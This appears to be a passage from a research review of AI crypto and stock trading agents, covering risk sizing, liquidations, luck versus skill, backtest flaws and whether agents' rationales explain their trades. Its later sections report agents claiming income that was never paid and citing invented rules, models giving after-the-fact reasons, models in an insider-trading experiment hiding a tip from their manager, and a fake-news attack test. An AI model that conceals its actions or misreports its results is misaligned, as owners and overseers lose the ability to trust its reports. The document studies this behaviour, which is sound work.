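For each DXAP position, Barton and colleagues measured volatility as the standard deviation of the coin's hourly price changes over the previous 24 hours. This is roughly the size of a typical hourly move. They then sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups.

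| Group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 bp |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 bp |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 bp |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 bp |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 bp |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 bp |

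Volatility rose 5.7-fold from the calmest group to the wildest, and median leverage did not move at all. Position sizes even grew somewhat.

A common alternative is to size positions in inverse proportion to volatility:

position = acceptable hourly swing / typical hourly move

An owner who accepts a typical swing of $21 an hour would hold $7,000 of a coin that moves 0.3% an hour, but only $1,200 of one that moves 1.75%. The median DXAP position, however, swung by about $11 an hour in the least volatile group and about $88 in the most volatile, so an agent's risk depended heavily on which coin it picked.

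Constant leverage also makes liquidation more likely in volatile coins. At 5x leverage, DXAP's simulator liquidates a position after the price moves about 19.6% against it. Random hourly moves partly cancel out, so a typical daily move is only about √24, or 4.9, times the hourly one. That is 1.5% in the calmest group of coins and 8.6% in the wildest. Liquidation therefore takes a move 13 times the typical daily size in the calmest group, but just over twice the typical size in the wildest.

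Barton and colleagues call this sizing the largest single defect in the DXAP record. The agents may be only partly to blame, since an owner who asked for leverage of 5 got it. It is also unclear how much sizing contributed to the worsening results. Without the liquidated positions, the median loss still grew 6.3-fold, from 8.5 bp to 53.6 bp. Volatility rose by a similar factor, 5.7, so the agents may have traded equally badly in every group and lost more because prices moved more.

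Other developers see constant settings as a strength. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents built by the researchers' own company, Hygentra. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, 18% of them with real orders. Three of the four kept the same median stop-loss distance in calm and volatile markets, which the researchers counted as discipline. This is good evidence that the agents followed their rules, but an agent's risk can change even when its settings don't. A stop-loss 1% away can go an ordinary hour without triggering in a calm market, but may trigger within an hour in a volatile one.

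The Hygentra agents also did better in volatile periods, gaining an average of 0.18% per trade when volatility was high and losing 0.04% when it was low. This does not directly contradict the DXAP results, because Naja and colleagues measured Bitcoin's volatility over 30 days, not each coin's over one day. Only 34 of their 208 days counted as highly volatile.

### Where the liquidations happened

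Only 205 of the 6,400 DXAP positions ended in liquidation, but they produced 74% of the gross losses. Agents that combined a momentum strategy, which bets that recent price moves will continue, with the highest trading-frequency setting accounted for 128 (62%) of the liquidated positions but about 11% of all positions.

Based on these percentages, roughly 18% of positions with this combination ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the others. Barton and colleagues also compared positions from the same day, to check whether these agents had merely traded on worse days. The odds of liquidation were still 22 times as high (uncertainty range about 13 to 37). Seventy agents had the combination, so the result does not come from just one or two of them.

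Momentum agents on lower frequency settings opened 411 positions and had no liquidations, although five or six would have been expected at the 1.4% rate. Momentum alone was therefore apparently not the problem.

The researchers conclude that liquidation risk is a choice owners make at setup. The pattern is strong enough to serve as a warning, but it doesn't show that turning down the frequency slider would prevent liquidations. Owners chose their own settings, and someone who wants momentum trades at maximum frequency may also ask for high leverage or loose stop-losses. A platform could test this by lowering the frequency for a random half of these agents and leaving everything else unchanged.

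Real agents would probably have had more liquidations than these figures suggest, because the simulator liquidates positions later than the exchange would.

### Gains that did not last

Barton and colleagues also looked at the best price available within 24 hours of each trade. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour at some point. Yet 49.3% of those positions closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of the best available gain.

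The agents may no longer have held their positions when the price peaked, because the measurement covers 24 hours and the median trade in a sample from August lasted only about two hours. The figures therefore don't prove that the agents found good trades and then lost the profits. Some may have held on until a gain disappeared, while others may have sold early or hit a stop-loss before the price turned.

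Nor does the 43.2% show that the agents were good at picking trades. Suppose prices were equally likely to rise or fall at every moment. The chance that a price moves by g in the right direction at some point within T hours is then about

2 × N(−g / (σ√T))

where σ is the typical hourly move and N is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 3% and T = 24, the formula gives 5% for the calmest group in the table above and 73% for the wildest. The average over the six groups is 42%, almost exactly what the agents achieved. Volatile coins often rise 3% in a day and often fall 3% as well.

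Market data from before a trade predicted fairly well how far the price would move in the agent's favour, but barely predicted how much of that gain the agent would keep. The 20% of trades with the highest predicted gains did worse than average, with a median loss of 71 basis points. Choosing coins with more potential profit probably meant choosing more volatile ones.

The agents could still have closed their trades better. In a replay of the same positions, adding a fixed bracket improved the average result by 39 basis points, mostly by preventing very large losses, but did not make the agents profitable.

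### Agents and retail traders

Agents won 41% of completed trades and human traders on Hyperliquid won 50%, but this comparison covers only the four days up to August 15. It includes 353 trades by agents and 16,009 by people with $1,000 to $100,000 in their accounts. Both groups held positions for about two hours. The median trade lost 0.094% for agents and gained 0.002% for humans. Over a full week, 15% of active agents made money, compared with 53% of the human accounts.

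The comparison is biased in both directions. The leaderboard sample probably overstates the humans' performance, while the agents mostly traded in a simulator that left out slippage and funding costs. Nobody can tell from these data which bias is larger.

The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the humans did, in about 78% of their new positions against 60%, and had roughly four times as much exposure relative to the size of their accounts. Four days of falling prices could make such agents look worse than equally skilled traders. The same tendency to bet on rising prices may have contributed to DXAP's losses earlier in the summer. In the price data that Naja and colleagues used, Bitcoin fell 20% in June and recovered only part of that in July.

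DXAP trades that lasted a day or longer had a median return of 0.23%, while those that lasted less than an hour had a median loss of 0.15%. A stop-loss closes many bad trades early, so the trades that last a day are disproportionately good ones. The difference therefore does not mean that an agent would profit by waiting longer.

### The search for an edge

Barton and colleagues looked in several places for an edge, a repeatable advantage in predicting prices, and did not find one. A ranking of 77,000 candidate trading signals did no better than chance. Adding 770,000 tokens of background text, about as much as several novels, did not measurably change the model's choices. Recommendations from a research sub-agent, which the main agent could consult, had no detectable value across 120 cases.

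The researchers also compared eight strategy styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of agents, and found no profit they could distinguish from luck in any of them. One of these 23 categories came close, with an average gain of 22.6 bp and an uncertainty range from −0.2 to 47 bp, but one such result is unsurprising among so many comparisons.

The agents reliably chased rising prices. Coins that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour made up about 2.5 times as large a share of their purchases as of the coins available. On average, the price had moved 1.37% in the direction of the agent's bet during the four hours before the trade. Over the next four hours it moved 0.07% the other way, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Within these fast-moving markets, the agents' picks did slightly worse over the next hour than random picks would have.

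A sample of 4,096 purchases in Terminal Pro showed a similar pattern, with slightly worse results the more a coin had already risen. The finding is more convincing than most of the others because it holds in two different markets, one of them with real money. When an agent cited "strong momentum" in its rationale, the rise in these markets was usually over, though an owner might find the phrase reassuring.

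These tests covered a few weeks or months, and an advantage of a few basis points per trade would be hard to detect in that time. They also cannot rule out an advantage that appears only in other markets.

### Other live records

Other public records are smaller or less detailed, but most also show losses. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money in autumn 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the winner finished with $12,231 and the last-placed model with $4,126. Together the six lost about 30% of their money. Nof1 later had eight models trade US technology stocks in four two-week contests. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their capital overall.

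The four Hygentra agents did better. They gained an average of 0.05% per trade after fees, despite winning only 45.3% of the time, because their average win was larger than their average loss. Three of the four leaned towards bets on falling prices during a period when Bitcoin at one point dropped 29%, so the market may have helped them as much as it hurt DXAP's agents.

Users of a cryptocurrency wallet created 688 agents over two months, the closest match to DXAP in size. DailyCoin's *Wallet V Launches Public Performance Benchmark for AI Trading Agents* reports that 42% of them broke even or better. This looks much higher than DXAP's 15%, but the figure comes from the wallet's own publicity and would include agents that never traded, since their profit is exactly zero.

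*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* covers 925,323 holders of tokens linked to AI agents. By February 2026, the holders' combined gains had turned into a loss of $191.7 million. The size of these figures does not necessarily make them better evidence about trading, because the price of a token named after an agent could collapse whether or not the agent traded well. Only three of ten prominent projects in the study actively traded pooled money, and the researchers could not confirm that those three did so without human help.

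DX Research Group's record cannot settle whether the operating layer matters more than the model, because every Terminal Pro agent used the same model, and 86 of the 91 DXAP agents active on July 22 shared another. *When Agents Trade* (2025) provides independent evidence that it does. In its live tests in cryptocurrency and stock markets, the agent's design affected the results more than the model did. Alpha Arena provides evidence against this for at least one kind of behaviour, how often agents trade. In one of its stock contests, with identical instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. An owner who switches an agent to a new model may therefore get very different trading from the same settings.

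## What can an owner learn from profit and loss alone?

An owner who switches an agent to a new model will probably judge the change by whether the account makes more money. Profit is a reasonable measure, but in most markets prices move so much that it takes years to distinguish all but the largest differences in skill from luck. A profit can also come from a risk that has not yet caused a loss, and the agents with the best records are often just the luckiest.

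### How long skill takes to show

Suppose an agent earns μ a year above the risk-free rate on average, and its yearly results typically vary by σ around that average. Its Sharpe ratio S is then μ / σ. After T years the owner can work out the average yearly return so far, but luck will typically make that figure wrong by about σ / √T. The t-statistic divides the average by this typical error:

t ≈ μ / (σ / √T) = S × √T

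Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. An agent with no skill has about a 2% chance of reaching that value. Setting t to 2 gives a waiting time of (2 / S)² years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the t-statistic reaches 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Even these waits are optimistic. After four years, an agent with a true ratio of 1 has only an even chance of showing a t-statistic above 2, because bad luck is as likely as good. It needs about eight years for an 80% chance. Checking the account every day instead of every year doesn't shorten the wait. The owner gets more results, but the average gain is much smaller relative to the swings over a day than over a year, and the two effects cancel out.

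Real test results fit the rule. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six language models as stock-trading agents through most or all of 2020, 2022 and 2026, in 91 runs. The rule implies that a Sharpe ratio measured over one year could be off by about 2 in either direction, a range of 4. The median range in Wang's data was 3.9. Wang also estimated each run's alpha, the part of the return that the market and common investment styles do not explain. With one year of data, the typical error in that estimate was 7.2 percentage points, so it would take about eight years to detect a true alpha of 5% a year.

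### The best of 100 agents

Suppose 100 people each fund an agent that has no skill. After a year, the agents' measured Sharpe ratios will be scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If their luck is independent, the best of the 100 would be expected to have a ratio of about 2.5, and there is a 90% chance that at least one passes the usual test. The best ratio would be even higher over a shorter record, at about 5 after three months.

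A customer who picks the top agent from a leaderboard therefore sees a result that luck could easily have produced. The fair comparison is with 2.5, not zero. If the agents trade alike, their luck is similar too, so the best one would stand out less by chance, but the customer rarely knows how alike they are or how many others were tried and dropped.

Developers face the same problem when they choose between versions of one agent. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. The developer is choosing among 12 candidates when picking the combination with the best average, and among 60 when picking the best single run. A standard correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, raises the threshold a result must pass according to the number of candidates and the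 length and shape of the record. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 published studies and found none that applied this or a similar correction. One study, of the FinMem system, chose the agent's risk setting by checking which one earned most during the test itself.

### Profits that hide a risk

Some strategies make steady profits only because their losses are rare. Suppose an agent gains $1 on 99% of days and loses $120 on the other 1%. Its average result is

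0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $120 = −$0.21 a day

so it loses money in the long run. But the chance of 60 days in a row without a loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. More than half of such owners would see $60 of profit and a spotless record. The Sharpe ratio would only reassure them, because a record with no variability has an infinite one.

A full year of results is not much more informative. Over 252 trading days, only 8% of these agents would avoid every loss, but 54% would still be in profit, because two losses cost $240 and the other 250 days earn $250. The strategy's true Sharpe ratio is about −0.28, so by the rule above, an owner would need around 50 years of results to be confident that it loses money. The rule is not accurate for such lopsided results, but the wait would clearly be long.

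Traders who sell insurance against market crashes get results like this, and so can an agent that uses high leverage and is rarely liquidated. The rare but costly liquidations in DXAP were losses of this kind. To find this risk before it causes a loss, the owner has to look at what the agent holds and work out how much a large price move would cost.

### Profits that come from the market

In 2022, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 18.6%. All six models in Wang's tests lost less on average, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3.7%. These smaller losses don't necessarily show skill, because the agents kept only 44% of their money in shares on average, and an account that is half in cash loses about half as much when shares fall. The same caution hurt their returns in 2026, when the fund gained 12.1% and no model averaged more than 8.1%.

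The agents did not time their caution well either. In the 2020 crash they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Exposure to the market and to styles such as favouring fast-growing companies accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the return left over after accounting for those exposures. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an uncertainty range from −4.7% to 0.1%. These agents traded once a week, with no tools or long memory and the same simple prompt, so a better-equipped agent might do better. But an owner who sees only the account balance can't tell how much of the return came from the agent's choices and how much from the market.

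### What live contests can show

Live contests have a big advantage over tests on past data because the outcomes can't already be in a model's training data. But they are very short. The table shows the Sharpe ratio an agent would need for its result to reach a t-statistic of 2.

| Contest | Length | Money | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | Just over two weeks | $10,000 of real money per model | About 10 |
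| Alpha Arena, US stocks | Two weeks per contest | $10,000 of real money per model | About 10 |
| Agent Market Arena | Two months | Simulated | About 5 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days | Simulated, without fees or spreads | About 5 |

According to Ross's *Zero alpha*, the models in Alpha Arena's first season could trade six cryptocurrencies and made a decision every three minutes. Each model therefore made thousands of decisions, but all in the same fortnight and the same market. Four of the six models lost money. ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, or 59%, based on the final balance ForkLog reports.

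The rankings then changed almost completely. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had finished the first season in first and second place, and were the only models to make a profit. After the stock contests ended on December 3, 2025, Aigazine listed five accounts, and those two were at the bottom with just under $6,000 each. Grok 4.20 led with $11,139, after gaining 12.11% in the official two weeks. OpenAI's model rose from last place to second. Anyone who had used the first season's ranking to choose a model for the next contest would have done badly. This doesn't prove that the first ranking was luck, because the market had changed and OpenAI had entered a newer model.

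*When Agents Trade* found that an agent's design matters more than its model. The study used Agent Market Arena to test four designs with five models each, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, in August and September 2025. Xu and colleagues note that the study did not fully report how much results varied between runs of the same agent, so the finding needs a longer test.

The organisers don't claim much for these contests. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season of Alpha Arena in which models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps per decision. Its founder told ThinkAdvisor that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet". In the same article, Jim Moran, co-founder of a financial data company, says most public experiments are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026),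 an overview from late November, describes Alpha Arena as a way to observe models under real financial pressure, not to sell trading tools. But Nof1 has a commercial interest, because its business is software that lets small investors build agents.

The losses are somewhat stronger evidence than the rankings, because far fewer of the 32 stock-contest results were profitable than we would expect from coin flips. But the models traded the same kind of shares in the same weeks, so the results are far from 32 independent tests.

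### Why backtests look too good

A backtest can avoid the problem of short records by covering many years, and anyone can repeat it, but its result can still mislead if the test has faults. The TradingAgents system had a best Sharpe ratio of 8.2 over three months, which gives a t-statistic of about 4, a value that luck alone would rarely produce. Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction, on five stocks over a year, in which the ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. The reproduction used different test conditions, and its published figures are too incomplete for others to recalculate the ratio. Even so, the drop is a reason for caution, because a t-statistic accounts for random luck but not for faults in the test.

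A common fault in backtests is giving the agent news too early. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for a day after a headline about good company results and bets against it after a headline about bad ones. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule traded on them at prices set before the news was published. When Wang released each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

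The model may also have memorized price moves from the test period in its training data. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked how individual stocks had moved during 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. But showing the model real company names did not improve its forecasts in the trading task. Memorization is therefore a good reason to distrust a backtest, but we can't assume it inflated every result.

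The choice of assets can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest US companies. Holding equal amounts of all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the index fund, because the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk. An agent could therefore beat the market by picking from it at random.

The ranking of strategies can also depend on how their orders fill. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) compares twelve strategies, five of them based on language models, on the same artificial price data. Orders filled almost perfectly in the first test, while in the second they arrived late, cost more and sometimes filled only in part. In a volatile market with two assets, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About 60%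 of pairs of strategies kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Simple rules took the top five places with near-perfect fills, but four of the five strategies based on language models moved into the top five under the harsher conditions.

Xue warns against reading this as a typical effect. Each run had only 12 decisions, many strategies had similar scores, and the uncertainty ranges were wide. Agreement was 0.82 in a calm market, and in the volatile market it rose to 0.85 when the test used ten assets. The result matters most for short contests between closely matched agents, like most of those above.

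Developers can also overestimate an agent when they check it during development. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports on agents that ranked futures contracts. When the developers checked the agents on randomly chosen days, the agents scored more than 0.2 higher than in a private test in 26 of 28 runs. Neighbouring days have similar market conditions, so a random day is not really new to an agent that has been tuned on the days around it. The gaps were smaller when the developers checked only on later dates. Xia and colleagues recommend splitting the data by date, keeping the final part sealed until the test, and including trading costs.

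These faults are hard to rule out from published work. None of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, what trading cost or how they picked the final version. Ten of the studies had real market prices and complete dates, but eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year. The reviewers picked the studies by hand and checked only what the studies reported, so the review does not show how many of the results are wrong.

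### The same agent with different results

Even a perfect backtest of a language-model agent would show only one of the results the agent could have produced. Zhang and colleagues had six models trade Bitcoin once a day through 2025, five times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Any two runs of DeepSeek V3.2 made the same choice about 84% of the time, yet its results ranged from a gain of about 10% to a loss of about 40%. One run of Gemini 3 Pro lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even. Each purchase put the whole account into Bitcoin, so small differences in timing cost a lot of money.

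Wang's agents spread their money over up to ten stocks, but two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random seed, still ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so an owner cannot rank most of the models from a single run of each.

Barton and colleagues found that small differences in timing can matter as much. In three comparisons, they ran identical set-ups on schedules shifted by 15 minutes. The paired results were −$88 and +$21, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75. In another check, identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart, so an owner who changes a prompt and sees a smaller difference has learned almost nothing about the prompt.

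Past results were also little help in predicting which agents would do well next. Barton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.018, practically zero, between DXAP agents' rankings in one period and the next. Some agents may still be better than others, but if so, luck affected the results too much for the difference to show in the rankings.

Choosing a different model made no measurable difference either. In June 2026, the researchers replayed 416 real trading situations from seven days with three leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.7-plus, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available trade. The average shortfall was between 263 and 265 basis points for all three models, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

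This is weaker evidence that the models perform equally well than the number 416 suggests, because all the situations came from one week and a modest difference could go unnoticed. In a related test in which the models had to trade, their picks were no better than chance. If nobody can predict prices a few hours ahead, a stronger model will not pick better than a weaker one. The models did differ in consistency. When the researchers repeated the same situation, Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%.

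The models differed even more in cost. The 416 decisions cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus. At those rates, an agent that runs every hour would cost about $4,300 a year with Claude, or 43% of a $10,000 account, and $170 with Qwen, or 1.7%. A backtest that leaves out the AI company's bill would overstate the owner's profit.

### When results are good evidence

Owners fund these agents to make money, so any check on them needs to include profit and loss. Results are also harder to fake than explanations, because the broker, not the agent, keeps the record. Some problems show up quickly. Fees hardly vary from week to week, so an owner can see within a month that an agent is trading too often, even if it takes years to find out whether its forecasts are any good.

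An owner can distinguish skill from luck sooner if the agent makes many independent trades. If the average gain per trade is m and results typically vary by s, the t-statistic after N independent trades is about (m / s) × √N. An agent that gains an average of 5 bp per trade, with results that typically vary by 2%, needs 6,400 trades to reach a t-statistic of 2. At 20 trades a day, that takes 320 days.

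But trades made at the same time are rarely independent. DXAP's uncertainty ranges were off by a factor of 2.5, which means its positions provided only as much information as one-sixth that number of independent positions. With that much overlap, the same agent would need about 40,000 trades, or five and a half years.

Advertising comes much closer to the ideal, because one person's purchase usually has little to do with another's. Suppose 2% of viewers buy a product, and an advertiser wants to know if a new auto-bidder setting raises that to 2.2%. Two randomly chosen groups of about 39,000 viewers each are enough for a t-statistic of 2, and a busy campaign could reach that number in days.

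An owner can tell sooner whether a trading agent has an advantage by comparing its returns with a benchmark's over the same days. Suppose an agent beats an index fund by 4% a year, and its own returns vary by 16% a year. An owner who looks only at the agent's returns would need 64 years to distinguish that advantage from chance. If the agent mostly moves with the index, so that the gap between their returns varies by only 4% a year, an owner who tracks the gap would need four years. Wang suggests that funders ask for an agent's alpha and the share of its money held in stocks, as well as its return.

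Scoring every trade separately also helps. Wang compared 9,101 purchases and sales with randomly chosen stocks from the same industry on the same day, and the agents did about as well as chance. The stocks the agents sold went on to beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early, a habit their account balances alone would not have revealed.

The agent may also change before its record is long enough to judge. OpenAI replaced its Alpha Arena model between one contest and the next. An owner who waits four years for a clear result will probably learn about a model that nobody uses any more. A strategy written as fixed code can build a longer record, though its market may change in the meantime.

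## Does the agent's stated rationale explain the trade?

An agent gives a rationale from its first trade, but it may take years of results to show whether the agent has any skill. The rationale is usually clear and sensible, and many owners will read little else besides the account balance. Experiments show that it can leave out what caused the trade, and records of live agents show that it can cite rules, instructions and income that do not exist. It is most useful as a set of claims to check.

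### Four things a rationale can be

Suppose an agent buys ether and writes that it did so because of strong momentum. This explanation could be true, meaning the agent would not have bought if the price had been flat. It could be plausible but written afterwards, if the model picked ether because it came first in a list and then wrote the kind of reason that usually goes with a purchase. It could be mistaken, if the price had hardly moved and the model misread the data. Or it could be deliberately false, if the agent bought on a confidential tip and cited momentum to hide the tip.

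The text could be identical in all four cases, so a reviewer has to compare it with other records or change something and run the agent again.

| Rationale | What led to the purchase | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The price rise | Show the agent the same market with a flat ether price | It stops buying and stops citing momentum |
| Plausible, written afterwards | Ether's place in a list | Move ether down the list without changing its price | It stops buying, although the momentum is still there |
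| Mistaken | A misread figure | Compare the stated figure with the data in the prompt | The figures differ |
| Deliberately false | A confidential tip | Remove the tip, then restore it and say that the manager already knows | It buys only with the tip, and mentions the tip only when hiding it is pointless |

A rationale can contain a mistake and still correctly state why the agent traded. If the agent bought because it misread a figure, correcting that figure would change both the trade and the explanation.

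*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a general version of the test. The researcher changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. *Project Ariadne* (2026) changes the reasoning itself, replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point. If the agent reaches the same decision, the original step probably did not affect it.

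One rerun is not enough, because agents often make different choices when given identical inputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In 26 of 30 answers to one prompt, a model misstated which numbers a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

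Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. If an agent buys ether about half the time, its buying rate must differ by about 26 percentage points between two sets of 30 runs to reach a t-statistic of 2. At the prices in Barton and colleagues' replay of real trading situations, those 60 runs would cost about $29 with Claude Fable 5 and $1.20 with Qwen3.7-plus. An owner could afford this for an occasional large trade, but not for every trade.

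The test can also mislead. If an agent has two good reasons for a purchase, removing one will not stop the purchase, even though the stated rationale was true. One edit can also change two things. If an edit makes ether's price flat, ether also drops out of the list of top gainers, and the reviewer cannot tell which change mattered.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how a model can produce a reason after the fact. Two models were told to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". No choice existed at that point, because every run contained exactly the same text and left the model in the same state. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across the ten options, and their explanations fitted whichever option had come up. The models did report the reason correctly when the prompt supplied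 a choice and a reason in advance.

Trading agents show a similar gap. In the swapped-name experiment that Barton and colleagues describe, models favoured tokens named after animals even when their explanations cited market data. The market data may have mattered too, since a name could decide the choice between two similar tokens. But an owner who read the explanations would not have learned that names influenced the choice at all.

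The prompt can encourage this kind of explanation. Terminal Pro's instructions called for a one- or two-line note with each decision, naming the strategy or slider and the key market signal. An agent following them would name a signal whether or not that signal had led to the trade.

News raises the same problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the records that trading agents leave, describes a test called AutoRedTrader that fed fake news to an agent. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade, so an item can enter a decision without causing it. The survey also describes an experiment in which a rival changed only how market data was presented, not the numbers, and the agents' pricing still shifted. An explanation that quoted every number correctly would not reveal that influence.

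*LiveTradeBench* (2025) used a second model to label whether each agent's reasoning referred to its position, past prices or news. Those labels describe what the agents wrote about, but they don't show whether those things influenced their trades. The study also delayed the agents' decisions and found that their results got worse. This is better evidence that the agents were using current information, though it does not show which information they used.

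An agent can also give a sound rationale for each trade and still miss the portfolio's main risk. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured pairs of shares whose prices move closely together, and justified its choice of each company separately. Both reasons might be correct, but the owner would be making nearly the same bet twice.

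Asking for a rationale can change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models made risky choices while giving no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a full mathematical one. More than half of the models built for reasoning, including GPT-5.1, were largely unaffected, but others changed their choices. An owner who turns on explanations to understand an agent may therefore get different trades from it.

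### Stated risk and actual risk

To make agents more careful, DXAP's developers required them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, before opening a position. Barton and colleagues found that agents stated this distance in 45.0% of entries but chose the same position sizes anyway. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

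The researchers think agents were more likely to state the distance when making an aggressive trade, so stating it probably did not cause the extra liquidations. The result still shows that an owner should not take the statement as a sign of caution.

The figure is also less informative than it seems, because at equal leverage it is the same no matter how volatile the coin is. The owner's settings largely determined the leverage, so the calculation could have little effect on it.

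Agents' stated plans matched their trades much better when the plans were tied to orders. Agents stated a stop-loss and a target in about 83% of entries, and they abandoned the plan in none of the 131 exits with a bracket. Barton and colleagues credit the tool that placed the standing orders. Agents could also have written their plans in a journal, but all ten journals the researchers sampled were empty.

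### Invented rules, deleted instructions and imaginary income

Some DXAP agents reported income from funding payments, although the simulator paid none. An owner who trusted these reports would have overestimated the agent's profit. Barton and colleagues calculate profit from filled orders rather than accepting an agent's own figures as evidence.

Invented rules also persisted after the prompt changes that had nearly removed them from sell decisions in testing. During Terminal Pro's live run, the share of trades with fabricated reasons fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks, but the share among decisions not to trade stayed between 41% and 54%. False reasons for not trading are easy to overlook because they leave no trade to examine and no fee on the account.

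The DXAP agent that kept following a deleted strategy for weeks cited that strategy in its rationale. This may well have been the true cause of its trades, but the strategy was no longer in force. The owner could have found the error by comparing the rationale with the current settings, whereas a vaguer explanation such as "good opportunity" would have hidden it.

Memory may have contributed to other failures. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to make less money, with a correlation of −0.2. The notes may have misled them, but agents may also write more notes when they are losing.

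### The insider-trading experiment

All of these errors can occur without any attempt to deceive. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) tested for deception directly in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 play an AI investment manager at a fictional company, under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it, and consistently hid this when reporting to its manager, though nobody had told it to lie.

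GPT-4 is now several generations old. Shkolnikov notes that changing its instructions from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading substantially changed how often it made the trade. The experiment also gave GPT-4 its role, its objective and the tempting opportunity, so the result does not show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own.

Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario in 2026 with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Open models let a researcher read the score the model gives each possible answer before it produces one. After the trade, each model was asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. The scores favoured hiding the tip more strongly when the manager did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even when no money depended on the answer.

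Failing to notice the tip would not explain this difference, because the tip was in the prompt either way. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording to only 8 and 1 with negative wording. An owner could not take any of these figures as the rate at which trading agents lie.

A motive alone also produced less concealment than a direct instruction. In one condition, the models learned that admitting the tip would forfeit the gains. Adding an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This suggests that owners should check their prompts for wording that invites a false report.

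A single false statement is weak evidence of intent because it can also come from chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can give a false answer even when it scored the true one higher. In a separate test with factual records, about one in five answers was false in the cases where the settings allowed a false answer.

An agent's text alone often can't show whether its stated rationale explains the trade. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI business agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims, but some of those claims could have been honest errors.

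*Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) describes a simulated trading desk that could help distinguish lies from errors. Two traders report their positions to a manager who cannot see what they hold. In one version, budgets depend on what the traders actually did, so they gain nothing by reporting falsely. In the other, the manager divides the money according to the reports. If false reports were much more common in the second version, honest error would be an unlikely explanation.

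### How often current agents cheat

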